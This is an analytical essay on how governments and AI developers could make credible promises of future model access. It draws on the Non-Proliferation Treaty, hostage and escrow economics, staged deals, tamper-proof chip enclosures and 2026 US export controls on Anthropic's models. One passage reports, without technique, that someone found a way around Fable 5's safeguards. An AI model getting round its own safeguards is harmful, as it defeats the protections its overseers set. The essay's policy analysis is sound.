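By the end of 1966, the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty should forbid the transfer of nuclear weapons technology. Many countries without nuclear weapons objected to a permanent division between nuclear and non-nuclear states. US intelligence had judged in 1958 that several of these countries could build a weapon within ten years. The two superpowers began revising the draft in the second half of 1967, and the UN General Assembly approved the final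 text in June 1968. Article IV commits all parties to "the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and scientific and technological information" for peaceful nuclear energy. Article III requires that inspections not hamper the parties' economic or technological development.

Stafford and Trager see the Goldilocks effect in these negotiations. The superpowers made concessions because some countries were close to a weapon, and most of the others accepted because they were not too close and wanted nuclear energy.

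Dane Swango disputed this reading in a 2014 article. He argued that the United States did not commit itself to helping the countries that renounced nuclear weapons when it agreed to the treaty, and that it was willing to share nuclear technology with some countries outside the treaty. But he also recorded that non-aligned countries and the superpowers' own allies said they could not join without something in exchange. It may be that the United States never intended a trade, but other countries signed because they thought they were getting one. Swango's account still fits poorly with Stafford and Trager's model, in which the leader shares only to keep its rival from racing. If the United States also helped countries that had promised nothing, it must have had other reasons, such as winning allies and selling reactors.

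The evidence on what nuclear assistance achieved is mixed. Stafford and Trager cite studies by Matthew Kroenig, by Matthew Fuhrmann, and by Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow as evidence that countries that receive civilian nuclear help are more likely to seek and eventually acquire weapons. Fuhrmann also found that countries that join the treaty are less likely to start a weapons programme. After India's nuclear test in 1974, most major suppliers made membership of non-proliferation agreements a condition of assistance, and Rebecca Davis Gibbons found that the prospect of this assistance persuaded some countries to join.

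Both findings can be true, because assistance makes it easier to build a weapon while the conditions attached to it give countries a reason not to. It is harder to say which effect is larger. Governments that secretly want a weapon have a particular reason to ask for a reactor, so assistance could look more dangerous than it is. The treaty could also look more effective than it is, because a government that never wanted a weapon loses little by signing. North Korea shows that a recipient can leave the treaty and keep what it has learned. It joined in 1985, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a weapon in 2006.

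The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is better evidence that states will exchange technology for restraint than that they will do so without monitoring. Countries that give up nuclear weapons have to accept inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency. No inspector checks whether the suppliers have shared as much technology as Article IV suggests, so only their half of the bargain is unmonitored. Nuclear technology also suits such a bargain better than AI does. A power station and a bomb need different materials and equipment at the final stages, whereas in AI the ordinary product and the dangerous one may be successive versions of the same model.

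### Proposals to trade access for restraint

Several proposals for AI have borrowed from this history. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* that a coalition of democracies should secure a lead in powerful AI, partly by limiting its adversaries' access to chips, and then offer the benefits to a widening group of countries in return for their support. He hoped that even the coalition's strongest adversaries would eventually prefer to stop competing and accept a share of the benefits.

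Stafford and Trager's model gives reasons both for and against this plan. A large lead makes the laggard want a deal. In the main example, a laggard ten discoveries behind gets −2.4 by accepting and −12.6 by racing. But the leader gets 35.3 by sharing and 37.5 by withholding, so the same lead removes the leader's reason to keep its promise. The coalition would need some other motive to go on sharing, such as fear of accidents. Fudenberg and Koh recount that by September 2026 Amodei was advocating slower development so that safety research could catch up. The earlier plan is therefore better read as his view in 2024 than as a current proposal.

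Dennis and colleagues suggest that leading states could promise a share of their technology or profits to other states that refrain from risky development. Access could also depend on taking part in international safety efforts, under what they call a "Grand Bargain". But they acknowledge that such promises would meet with scepticism, partly because of the record on foreign aid. The United Nations has long had a target for rich countries to give 0.7% of national income in aid, but in 2023 only five of 31 countries in the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies, exceeded it. They also warn that a country that plans on receiving AI benefits and then loses them could be more vulnerable than if it had never been offered any.

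Many of the countries that Dennis and colleagues want to help have no prospect of building a frontier model, so the model suggests that their restraint is worth little to the leader. A promise to them has to rest on something else, such as the leader's wish for allies or new customers. The countries best placed to bargain over restraint are those that could plausibly catch up. In January 2025, Dennis and colleagues named France, Canada and the United Arab Emirates as places, besides the United States and China, where companies were pursuing frontier models. If one of these countries agreed not to develop rival models in return for access, it would give up the prospect of catching up that made the leader willing to deal with it.

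Scher and colleagues, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, go much further and propose that the United States and China lead a worldwide halt to progress toward superintelligence. The agreement would forbid training runs of more than 10²⁴ calculations, about a quarter of their estimate for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in early 2025. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring. To encourage other countries to join, the coalition could offer them security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, and impose sanctions if that wasn't enough.

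This agreement differs from Stafford and Trager's trade because the leader stops too. With no new discoveries to share, it could offer only existing models and the machines to run them. The coalition would also locate the world's AI chips and monitor their use so that member countries could not resume racing, but this would remove the threat that enforces the promise in Stafford and Trager's model. A small country would depend on an executive council, initially the United States and China, to maintain its access. Its best protection might be that the council needed its help to find hidden chips.

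Scher and colleagues don't expect the parties to trust each other, so verification is central to their plan. Gan's results suggest that verification would get harder the longer a halt lasted. If computing power keeps growing during a pause, a country that cheats can reach the frozen frontier sooner, so the others have less time to respond. In his scenario, the time the follower needs to catch up falls from 12 months at the start of a pause to 5.7 months after two years. Deterring a secret advance then takes more monitoring, and after about 19 months the necessary monitoring costs more than cooperation is worth to at least one of the two countries. Halving the cost of monitoring would extend this to about 32 months, while doubling it would rule out cooperation from the start. These dates depend on invented values, but the growing need for monitoring is a problem for a halt that Scher and colleagues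 think might have to last for decades. The parties would have to limit the growth of computing power, or keep making monitoring cheaper, for as long as the halt continued.

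## What can be put up as security for the promise?

A promisor can also hand over something valuable and agree to forfeit it if the promise is broken. This protects a recipient that can no longer threaten the promisor. Medieval rulers gave relatives as hostages for the same reason, and economists still call this kind of security a hostage. *Credible Commitments* (Williamson, 1983) links such commitments to irreversible, specialised investments that companies can make to safeguard a relationship. Anthropic's work adapting its software to Amazon's chips is a hostage of this kind.

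### How much security is enough

*Commitments by Hostage Posting* (Raub 2009) shows that security binds a promisor if losing it would cost more than the breach would gain. If the state can prove a breach only some of the time, the security has to be proportionally larger. The developer in the worked example saves 12 by withholding access. With a 30% chance of proof, a dishonest developer that posted 40 would lose 0.3 × 40 = 12 on average, so the security has to be more than 40.

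| Cost of granting access | Chance of proving a breach | Security needed |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 100% | 12 |
| 12 | 30% | 40 |
| 60, for a decisive model | 100% | 60 |
| 60, for a decisive model | 30% | 200 |

At exactly these amounts the developer is indifferent between keeping and breaking the promise, so it should post slightly more. An honest developer that never lost its security by mistake would be willing to post any amount, but Raub points out that in practice people post limited sums, which he explains by the risk of losing the security without having acted in bad faith. Suppose an arbitrator wrongly finds an honest developer in breach 5% of the time. Breaking the promise then raises the chance of forfeiture from 5% to 30%, so the security has to be at least 12/0.25 = 48. But the developer gains only 8 from the deal, so it will not post more than 8/0.05 = 160. If the arbitrator wrongly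 found honest developers in breach more than 12% of the time, no amount would satisfy both conditions.

Security is also expensive to provide. If money held by a third party earns five percentage points a year less than the developer could earn with it, security of 40 costs the developer 2 a year. Security of 200 costs 10 a year, which is more than the developer gains from the deal.

The parties have to decide who gets forfeited security. If the state gets all 40, a breach brings it 12 on average, which more than covers its investment of 10. Raub mentions laboratory experiments in which such compensation strongly increased trust. But compensation also gives the state a reason to allege breaches falsely. Parisi (2017) explains that a good hostage is therefore worth a lot to the giver and little to the holder. He recounts Williamson's analogy of a besieged king who gives up the uglier of his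 two daughters, so that the enemy is less tempted to run away with her. A contract can similarly reduce the state's temptation by paying it only its actual loss and giving the rest to a charity.

The holder must also be willing to carry out the forfeiture. In *The Hostage Problem*, Friedman describes how King Stephen of England took the nobleman John Marshal's young son hostage to guarantee that John would surrender a castle. When John prepared for a siege instead, Stephen threatened to kill the boy. John replied that he could still make more sons, and Stephen let the boy live. The king had overestimated both the hostage's worth to John and his own willingness to harm a child. A state whose ministries depend on a developer's models might be just as reluctant to punish that developer. One remedy is to make the punishment automatic. Patell and Guest discuss a speculative mechanism that would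 destroy or lock important American assets if it detected an American first strike.

### Why spending money up front may prove nothing

Patell and Guest describe four kinds of costly signal, actions that could make a promise more believable because the promisor gives something up by taking them. The examples here apply these signals to an access deal.

| Kind | When the promisor pays | Example |
|---|---|---|
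| Tying hands | Later, and only if it breaks the promise | A public promise that would embarrass the developer if it broke it |
| Sunk cost | At once, whatever it does later | An expensive new office in the recipient's capital |
| Instalment cost | Later, whatever it does | Rent for that office under a lease the developer cannot cancel |
| Reducible cost | At once, but it recovers the money by keeping the promise | Money held by a neutral bank |

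Sunk and instalment costs can only help the recipient tell honest promisors from dishonest ones, because they do not change what the promisor will prefer when the promise falls due. They help only if honest promisors are willing to pay more than dishonest ones. In the worked example, a dishonest developer would pay more for the state's trust, because it gains 20 from the deal and an honest developer gains 8. Patell and Guest find the same problem when a state is about to get a decisive advantage. A restrained state would give up something to avoid a preventive war, but an aggressive state would give up more, because avoiding the war would also give it the chance to dominate its rivals.

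In an ordinary relationship, where the state and the developer repeat the exchange with every generation of models, an up-front cost can show the state how patient the developer is. A developer with a discount factor of 0.9 would keep its promises and expect to gain 80 in total. A developer with a discount factor of 0.5 would break the first promise and gain 20. If the state demanded that the developer first spend 30 on something useless, only the patient developer would agree. This doesn't work for a decisive model, because then the dishonest developer has the most to gain.

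Tying hands changes the promisor's later incentives, but the penalty for breaking the promise may be small. Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a leader for breaking a promise to an adversary if the United States gained from it. Foreign disapproval would also matter less to a country that no longer needed other countries. They consider reducible costs more promising because these don't depend on anyone's disapproval.

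### Money in escrow and chips abroad

In an escrow arrangement, a third party holds an asset and releases it on agreed conditions. Patell and Guest identify three difficulties with using escrow to guarantee American restraint: when to return the assets, how much to deposit, and how to stop the United States from taking them back by force.

An ordinary access deal can solve the timing problem by returning the security gradually. If a year's access costs the developer 3 per quarter and the state can always prove a breach, the holder can keep 12 at the start and return 3 after each quarter. The remaining security then always equals what the developer could save by stopping. But a promise of lasting restraint has no end date, so the United States could wait until it got its money back and then break the promise. Patell and Guest suggest returning the assets a fixed time after the country reaches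 an agreed level of AI, which would give its adversaries time to catch up or negotiate.

The right amount is hard to set because the gain from a breach may grow. If the gain grew by half each year, security of 40 would have to rise to 135 within three years. Patell and Guest suggest increasing the deposit as the American economy grows, or depositing things that AI would not make more plentiful, such as prized historical artefacts. To discourage theft, the holder could destroy the assets as soon as it noticed a breach. An aggressor would then have to strike its victim and the holder at the same time.

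Patell and Guest consider chips a promising asset for escrow because their owner can keep using them while they are in escrow. The United States could house many of its AI chips in a country over which it has little control and run them remotely. If the United States broke its promise, the host country could seize or destroy the chips. The deposit could last indefinitely, so the two countries would not have to settle when to return it.

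A developer could pledge chips in the same way by placing them in the recipient's country. The state could then switch them off without going to court, so it would need to observe a breach but not prove it. If the state noticed every breach, chips worth slightly more than 12 to the developer would be enough, compared with a deposit of 40. But chips become outdated. If they lost a quarter of their value each year, the developer would have to keep adding new ones.

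Working AI chips are risky security because the host holding them would find them very useful. It might seize them even if the developer has kept its promise, much as governments took over mines once foreign companies had dug them. The developer could reduce this temptation by using chips that work only with its own cryptographic keys. The host could still deprive the developer of the chips, but could not use them itself.

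### Exchange in stages

Dividing a deal into stages reduces the amount of security it needs. Suppose the state in the worked example pays for its data centres in four equal parts and receives a quarter of the access after each. The developer can now save only 3 by skipping a delivery, because the state would then stop paying. Security of 3 is enough if the state can always prove a breach, and 10 is enough if it has a 30% chance of proving one. Without any security, the developer would skip the last delivery, and the expectation of this could make the earlier stages fail too.

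The stages also need to be similar in size. If the first three deliveries cost the developer 1 each and the last costs 9, the deal needs security of 9.

The United States and North Korea tried a staged exchange in the Agreed Framework of October 1994. North Korea agreed to freeze its plutonium programme, and an American-led consortium was to build it two nuclear power reactors of a type less suited to making bombs. The target date was 2003. The main steps were these:

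1. North Korea would freeze its existing reactor, its plutonium plant and two unfinished reactors under international inspection, and receive 500,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil a year.
2. Once a significant part of the reactor project was complete, but before the key nuclear components arrived, North Korea would let inspectors check its full nuclear history.
3. North Korea would finish dismantling its old facilities when the new reactors were complete.

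The freeze held for about eight years, but the oil often arrived late, and construction of the reactors fell so far behind that workers didn't pour the first concrete until August 2002. In October 2002, American officials said that North Korea had admitted to a secret programme to enrich uranium, another route to a bomb. North Korea later denied having admitted this. The consortium stopped the oil shipments, and North Korea expelled the inspectors and restarted its reactor. The two sides never reached the second step.

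The small exchanges of oil for a freeze that inspectors could see worked fairly well. The most valuable concessions were due at the end, when each side would lose much of its leverage over the other. A freeze is easy to reverse, so North Korea could still punish late deliveries by resuming its programme. After dismantling its facilities, it would have had to rely on American goodwill. The uranium programme was outside the facilities that inspectors were watching, much as a hidden model would be outside the models a developer had declared. A more sceptical American government also took office in 2001, so the collapse doesn't show that staging itself was at fault.

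A developer that has shared every earlier model can still gain a great deal by withholding a decisive one, so sharing that model would be like the last step of the Agreed Framework.

### Why a fair exchange needs a third party

When two parties swap digital files piece by piece, one of them can still withhold the last piece. In 1999 the computer scientists Henning Pagnia and Felix Gärtner proved that no fixed procedure can guarantee a fair exchange between two parties who distrust each other without a trusted third party.

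The reason is an argument similar to backward induction. Suppose such a procedure existed, and consider its last message. The sender receives nothing afterwards, so it already has everything it was promised and could leave the message out. For the exchange to be fair even then, the recipient must also have everything already. The last message is therefore unnecessary. The same reasoning applies to the message before it, and so on until none are left, so the two sides would have to complete the exchange without communicating.

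The two sides could try to make the last piece of the exchange too small to matter by trading the keys to two encrypted files one bit at a time. If one side stops, it is only one bit ahead. But it can find the remaining bits by trying every possibility, and a side with about a thousand times the other's computing power can stop ten bits earlier. A leading AI developer is likely to have such an advantage over a small state.

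A third party can hold what it needs to complete an exchange and act only if somebody complains. But sometimes it has to handle the assets, as Algeria did for the United States and Iran in January 1981. The United States transferred about $8 billion of frozen Iranian assets to an account at the Bank of England in the name of Algeria's central bank. The money was to be released once Algeria certified that 52 American hostages had left Iran, and the exchange succeeded.

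The same agreement set up a longer-lasting security account to compensate American claimants. Iran promised to top it up whenever it fell below $500 million. In 2000 the tribunal handling the claims found that Iran had failed to do so since 1992. Escrow worked well for a single swap, but the promise to keep adding security was hard to enforce. A developer required to add new chips or models to an escrow every year would face the same temptation to stop.

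### Copies of the weights

An escrow agent can hold model weights as well as money. A developer could deposit an encrypted copy of its weights, which the agent would release if the developer wrongly ended a state's access. Business customers have long used similar arrangements for software. The supplier deposits its source code, and the agent releases it if the supplier goes bankrupt or stops maintaining the product.

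The parties could split the decryption key among several trustees so that they don't have to rely on just one. In 1979, Adi Shamir published a method that lets, for example, any three of five trustees reconstruct a key, while any two learn nothing about it. If each trustee had an independent 5% chance of being corrupt, the chance that at least three were corrupt would be about 0.1%. If each had an independent 10% chance of wrongly refusing to help, the chance that they blocked a justified release would be about 0.9%. With a single trustee, these chances would be 5% and 10%.

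Depositing the weights protects access only to a model that already exists. The developer has no weights to deposit for its next model until it has trained that model, and a promise to deposit them afterwards is another promise of future access.

Old weights can still serve as security for a new promise. If the developer would lose more than 12 from their release, perhaps because competitors could use them, it would rather share its next ordinary model. But the old weights lose value when the new model appears, so the security is weakest when the state most needs it. A mistaken release would also be permanent, and could be dangerous if the model had the cybersecurity skills of Claude Mythos.

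### Shares in the developer

Microsoft's stake of about 27% in OpenAI gives it a different kind of protection. If OpenAI profited by withholding a model from Microsoft, Microsoft would share in that profit.

Suppose the state in the worked example receives 27% of the developer as part of the deal. If the developer breaks its promise and gains 20, the state's shares are worth 5.4, so it loses 4.6 instead of 10. If the developer keeps its promise, the state gains 22.2 instead of 20. It can now invest if it thinks the promise has more than a 17% chance of being kept, down from one third. Unlike a fixed deposit, the shares also become more valuable if the developer's models do.

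But the shares don't make the developer more likely to deliver. It still gains 12 by withholding access, and the state's share of that gain does not change the decision unless the state has enough votes to influence it. Under the 2025 restructuring, OpenAI's nonprofit foundation kept the power to appoint the company's board, so Microsoft could not simply order OpenAI to deliver. OpenAI can also issue new shares, which would reduce Microsoft's percentage.

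Giving the developer a stake in the state's companies, rather than the reverse, would bind it to its promise. If access is worth 30 to those companies and the developer owns more than 40% of the resulting profit, it gains more than 12 by delivering. This works only if the developer still cares about profit after it has built a decisive model. OpenAI has warned its investors that it may be difficult to know what role money will play once AGI exists.

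### Hardware that enforces the terms

The third party could also be a machine. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, propose sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor, which can check everything that enters or leaves the chip. If anyone tries to open the enclosure, it erases the secret keys and can also disable the chip permanently. They call such devices flexHEGs. An access deal could use them as follows:

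1. The state installs the devices in its own data centre.
2. The developer encrypts its weights so that only those devices can decrypt them.
3. The devices run the model for the state and keep its questions private. They refuse to release the weights, alter the model or remove its safeguards.

The state would then have access that the developer could not withdraw, but would never hold a usable copy of the weights. This would give the recipient the main advantage of weights and the developer the main advantage of servers. Patell and Guest call a measure a "foreclosure guarantee" if it makes breaking a promise difficult or impossible, rather than just expensive.

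Petrie and colleagues suggest that devices might have to install an update every three months or stop working. If the developer controlled the updates, it could end the state's access by withholding one. The state should therefore insist on a permanent right to run the model it already has, or on updates that need its approval as well as the developer's.

The devices would be less useful for a model that doesn't exist yet. They could block a new model from running until the developer had encrypted a copy for the state, but they could not force the developer to train one. The developer could also train the model on ordinary chips. Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that even a binding international agreement would not constrain a state permanently if that state could make chips without the mechanism.

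Both sides would also have to trust the device. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) suggests that rival countries could design it together, or that each could supply its own processor and the device would lock if the two processors disagreed. It also proposes that inspectors oversee the factories and test a random one in 1,000 finished devices. If somebody had tampered with 1,000 devices, this would catch at least one 63% of the time. But the paper notes that a single compromised device may be enough to steal a model, and the test would catch that device only 0.1% of the time. Random sampling is much better protection against secret large-scale training than against theft of the weights.

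Nobody can rely on such devices for a deal today. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible, but they estimate that strong physical security and sophisticated checks could take several years to develop. They expect early versions to be less secure. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes flexHEGs as conceptual. An access deal signed now could require the developer to adopt the devices when they become available, but the state would need some other security until then.

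### Commitments written as programs

Computer scientists have studied an even more direct solution, in which each party acts through a program that the other can read. *Conditional strategy equilibrium* (2021) traces the idea of committing to a conditional choice to Thomas Schelling's 1956 work on bargaining, and credits Moshe Tennenholtz with introducing "program equilibrium" in 2004.

Suppose two developers could each give the other access to a model. Access is worth 30 to the recipient and costs the provider 12, so each gains 18 if both deliver. But each saves 12 by withholding, whatever the other does. Now suppose each developer submits a program to make the decision, and both submit the same one: "If the other program is identical to this one, deliver; otherwise withhold." Both programs deliver. If one developer submitted a different program, the other developer's program would withhold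 access and the first developer would gain nothing, so neither has a reason to change.

An ordinary one-sided commitment would not achieve this, because if one developer promised to deliver unconditionally, the other would have an incentive to withhold. But requiring identical programs is fragile, since a single extra space in one program could prevent cooperation. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) also objects that each side has to reveal its strategy or source code, which may be impractical, and that their commitments may be incompatible.

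Hidden information can prevent a deal even between programs that keep their promises. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) studies programs that reveal private information only on certain conditions. For example, a developer's program could reveal that its model is strong only if the state's program would then pay a fair price and not use the information to bargain harder. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that, under certain conditions, such programs can achieve efficient outcomes without a third party.

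This result doesn't contradict the impossibility of fair exchange, because it assumes conditions that two distrustful parties lack. DiGiovanni and Clifton build on work about "mutually transparent computer agents", which can read each other's code. Each side must also know that this code will make the actual decision and that nobody can replace it afterwards. A company's board or a government cannot offer that assurance. It would also be hard to get from a large neural network, because a person can read all its weights without knowing how it will act. The approach is more realistic for a small part of a deal, such as the software that releases money from escrow or the rules inside a flexHEG. Both sides would then have to trust the machine that runs the software, so they would still need something like a third party.

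### Giving up control instead of promising benefits

A promisor can also give the recipient some control over future decisions, so the recipient doesn't have to rely on the promisor's goodwill. Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson (2000) used this idea to explain why European elites gave more people the vote in the nineteenth century. Elites who feared a revolution could promise to share their wealth, but they would have little reason to keep the promise once the unrest passed. Extending the vote gave poorer citizens lasting influence over taxes and spending.

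A simplified version shows when such a step is necessary. Suppose the elite can transfer 10 to the poor each year, a revolution would be worth 40 to the poor, and the discount factor is 0.9. The elite makes the transfer only in years when a revolution is possible. If a revolution is possible this year, and is possible with probability *r* in each later year, the promised transfers are worth 10 + 90*r*. This reaches 40 only if *r* is at least one third. If *r* is lower, the poor do better to revolt than to accept the promise. If they have the vote and can insist on the transfer every year, it is worth 100, so they have no reason to revolt.

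A lasting threat can make a promise of benefits believable, but people who pose only a brief threat do better to use it to gain control. Acemoglu and Robinson suggested that German elites could rely more on welfare programmes because the country's workers were well organised and remained a threat. Alessandro Lizzeri and Nicola Persico (2004) explained the extension of the vote differently, arguing that much of the British elite wanted a larger electorate because it would make politicians spend more on public services and less on favours.

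Benefit-sharing means giving another country money, services or monitored access to models without greatly changing the balance of power. Power-sharing means giving it something that does change the balance, such as the weights of the best models or a veto over how the leading country develops and uses them. The two overlap, because a large enough payment that nobody can take back also gives a country power. A country that gives up its own AI programme has more reason to demand power-sharing, since it may soon lose the means to insist on its benefits.

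Suppose the developer's next model is decisive and would earn it 80 if it withheld access from the state, or 20 if it gave access. If the developer has only made a promise, it gains 60 by withholding. But if it cannot run the model without the state's approval, withholding earns it nothing, so it prefers to give access and earn 20. The veto has the same effect as a deposit of up to 200. FlexHEGs could enforce such an arrangement, and Petrie and colleagues mention that FlexHEGs could require several states' approval for large new training runs.

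The state could misuse the veto by demanding part of the remaining 20. If the two sides split that amount evenly, the developer would keep 10. If training the model had cost 15, the developer would have been better off not training it. The developer could protect itself by agreeing to a narrower veto that ends as soon as an outside laboratory confirms that the state has working access to the same model. The laboratory would have to examine only a model that both sides wanted it to see.

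## What happens when a government can overrule the promise?

A recipient is safer if it can veto what the developer does next. But the developer's own government may also hold a veto, which makes the recipient less safe because the developer can then deliver only what its government allows. Requiring the developer to post a deposit doesn't solve this problem. If the developer had to forfeit the deposit even when the law forbade delivery, it would be insuring the recipient against the government's decisions, and it would charge for that or refuse. If the contract excuses the developer in such a case, the recipient bears the risk.

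### A promise that needs permission

The state in the worked example needs a better than one-in-three chance of delivery. It now has to multiply the chance that the developer will want to deliver by the chance that the developer's government will let it. If the first is 90% and the second is 35%, the chance of delivery is 31.5%, and the state should keep its money. The risk grows with the time until delivery. If the government has a 10% chance of imposing a ban in any year, the chance of five years without a ban is 59%.

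Governments are also most likely to block the best models. A state that paid for future access could then have a good chance of receiving it and still lose money, because it would get access only when access was worth least. The same problem arises with a developer that would withhold only a decisive model.

### The export controls of June 2026

Anthropic first offered Claude Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing, its programme for finding and fixing flaws in important software, then announced wider access on 2 June 2026. The White House published an executive order on advanced AI the same day, according to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis from the British defence think tank RUSI. Under the order, developers would voluntarily show certain new models to the US government before any other partner, and a classified threshold would determine which models it covered.

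Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 a week later, on 9 June. They share an underlying model, but Fable 5 has stronger safeguards. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern. The order took effect at once and Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in time, so it cut off everyone, including Americans. Its older models stayed available.

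The government had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026), a CNN report, says that Amazon found it. Amazon's own research thus led to its cloud customers losing access, though Anthropic had promised them future generations of Claude. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that several weaker models could find the same software flaws, and that the technique exposed none of Mythos's special abilities. Anthropic had an obvious interest in reaching that conclusion. The paper also says that researchers at the US testing centre agreed Anthropic's safeguards were very strong.

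On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 for over 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to Fortune (2026). The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Mythos 5 did not return worldwide then, and Anthropic was still coordinating with the government about the other Glasswing partners, including those abroad.

DW lists the conditions in a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks and fix them, to report malicious activity, and to cooperate on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models. Lutnick could reimpose the restrictions if Anthropic broke these commitments or if circumstances changed. A foreign customer's access therefore now depends partly on an arrangement between Anthropic and the Commerce Department in which the customer has no say.

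The government soon treated OpenAI similarly, but without an order. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported on 25 June that the White House had asked the company to offer GPT-5.6 only to government-approved partners before any wider release. OpenAI said that such a process should not become the long-term default. In July, Constantin's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (2026) relayed a CNBC report that the government now had to approve the partner lists of Glasswing and its OpenAI equivalent, Daybreak. But an official quoted in Benzinga's *Trump Administration Seeks Control* said that decisions on the timing and scope of releases "rest entirely with the companies". A foreign government whose application failed could not tell from these accounts whether the company or the US government was responsible.

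### Bad faith or inability

Reputation protects a promise only if others can see who broke it. Suppose the state thinks there is an 80% chance that a developer is honest and delivers whenever it is allowed to, and a 20% chance that it is dishonest and never delivers. Without government interference, a single missed delivery would prove dishonesty. But if the government secretly blocks 30% of deliveries, one missed delivery raises the chance of dishonesty only from 20% to 45%. The chance that the next delivery arrives is still 38%, above the one-third threshold for investing, so the state should invest again. A second missed delivery cuts that chance to 19%, and the state should leave.

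A dishonest developer thus gets paid twice before it loses its customer, while an honest one has a 9% chance of losing its customer because of two early vetoes.

A developer that only weighs costs and benefits also gains an excuse for breaking its promise. In the example of repeated dealing, it needed a discount factor of at least 0.6 to keep its promise, because the state would leave after any breach. If the state accepts "our government stopped us" half of the time, the developer needs at least 0.75. It may also have little reason to fight a real ban, because it already has the data centres and a ban saves it the cost of delivery.

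Anthropic had good reason to fight the June order, since it was losing sales and had to apologise to its customers. The order was also formal, and nobody disputed that it existed. A recipient could therefore be fairly sure that Anthropic was unable to deliver rather than unwilling.

The dispute over Britain's AI Security Institute in September was much less clear. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) reported on 9 September that Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1 without sending it to the institute, and called this the first time Anthropic had bypassed the British testers. Politico reported only on 24 September that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the institute until US officials had tested them. Even a day later, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*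 (Kelly, 2026) said that Anthropic had "declined" to submit a model for the second time in a month.

Anthropic had hinted at this when it announced Mythos 5.1, mentioning that it was working with the US government to expand access to partners at home and abroad (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). But nobody had published an order, and early testing earns Anthropic little money, so its silence was weaker evidence of good faith than its protest in June. An administration official told Politico that the policy had been for the US to review first "with every new frontier model". Yet the British institute had helped to test Fable 5's safeguards before the model's release in June. Either US officials had finished their own review by then, or the policy was newer than the official implied.

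On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its request. The White House and both companies did not immediately respond to Reuters (The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models*, 2026). Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, confirmed the next day that testing would continue. He had reportedly lobbied for the change, and he credited close work with the United States. Punishing Anthropic would probably have achieved nothing. Asked whether the arrangement would last, Narayan said a country relying on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (Bloomberg, quoted in Stan, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*, 2026).

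The European Union's wait for Mythos is harder to explain because it had at least three possible causes. European Commission officials visited San Francisco in late May to discuss joining Glasswing. By 1 June Anthropic had offered access to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, but the two sides had not settled the terms. They still had to agree on how much access Anthropic would get to European systems while the model ran, according to Mediafax's *Anthropic oferă UE acces la Mythos*, a Romanian account of a Financial Times story. Anthropic had also told the EU that it needed the US government's permission, and the administration generally opposed sharing the model with foreign governments, according to CNBC's sources in Investor.bg's *Anthropic дава на ЕС достъп до АІ модела си Mythos*. The export controls followed within two weeks.

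AFP's *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026) reported that ENISA was testing Mythos 5 by 10 September, about three months after the offer. The Commission presumably knows how much of the delay its own negotiators caused, but it would find it harder to tell how much of the rest was due to Anthropic and how much to Washington.

A contract can make such cases easier to judge by excusing the developer only if it produces a written order and challenges that order in court. According to RUSI, Microsoft has similarly promised its European customers that it will go to court if any government orders it to suspend its European cloud services. Microsoft cannot promise to win, but customers can check whether it has filed a lawsuit. An informal request, like the one in September, would not excuse the developer under such a contract. The developer would have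 to insist on a written order, which a company that needs the government's goodwill may be reluctant to do.

### What developers promised about testing

Whether Anthropic broke a promise to Britain in September depends on what it had promised. In June 2023 the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, said that three leading developers had committed to giving Britain early or priority access to their models. The public record supports much less than what many people came to believe, which was that the companies had agreed to submit every new model before release.

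| Date | Promise | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic will give Britain "early or priority access to models", according to Sunak | Which models, how early and for how long |
| July 2023 | Seven American companies tell the White House that they will test their systems before release, partly through independent experts | Whether any government will be among the testers |
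| November 2023 | Governments and companies at the Bletchley Park summit in England agree to work together on testing new models | Whether any company has to submit a model |
| August 2024 | OpenAI and Anthropic agree to let the US testing centre examine major new models before and after release | Which models are "major" |
| June 2026 | Anthropic offers the US government early access to models that "materially advance the capability frontier" in areas relevant to national security | Who decides whether a model does so |

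In the published summary of the Bletchley plan, no named company committed to submitting its future models to the British institute. Politico reported in 2024 that OpenAI and Meta were about to release new models without giving the institute access. Nick Clegg, then a senior executive at Meta, objected to "jumping through hoops" in every country and said the company's main relationship was with the American institute. Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark called testing before release a nice idea but very difficult to implement.

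The companies may have believed they had promised only to cooperate, while British officials believed they had secured access. But the companies also gained from the misunderstanding, since they received credit for a firmer promise than they had made, and they did little in public to correct it. Leading developers later voluntarily let the institute test models before release. When Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1, it departed from a practice that Britain had come to rely on, but Britain would have had trouble showing that Anthropic had broken an agreement.

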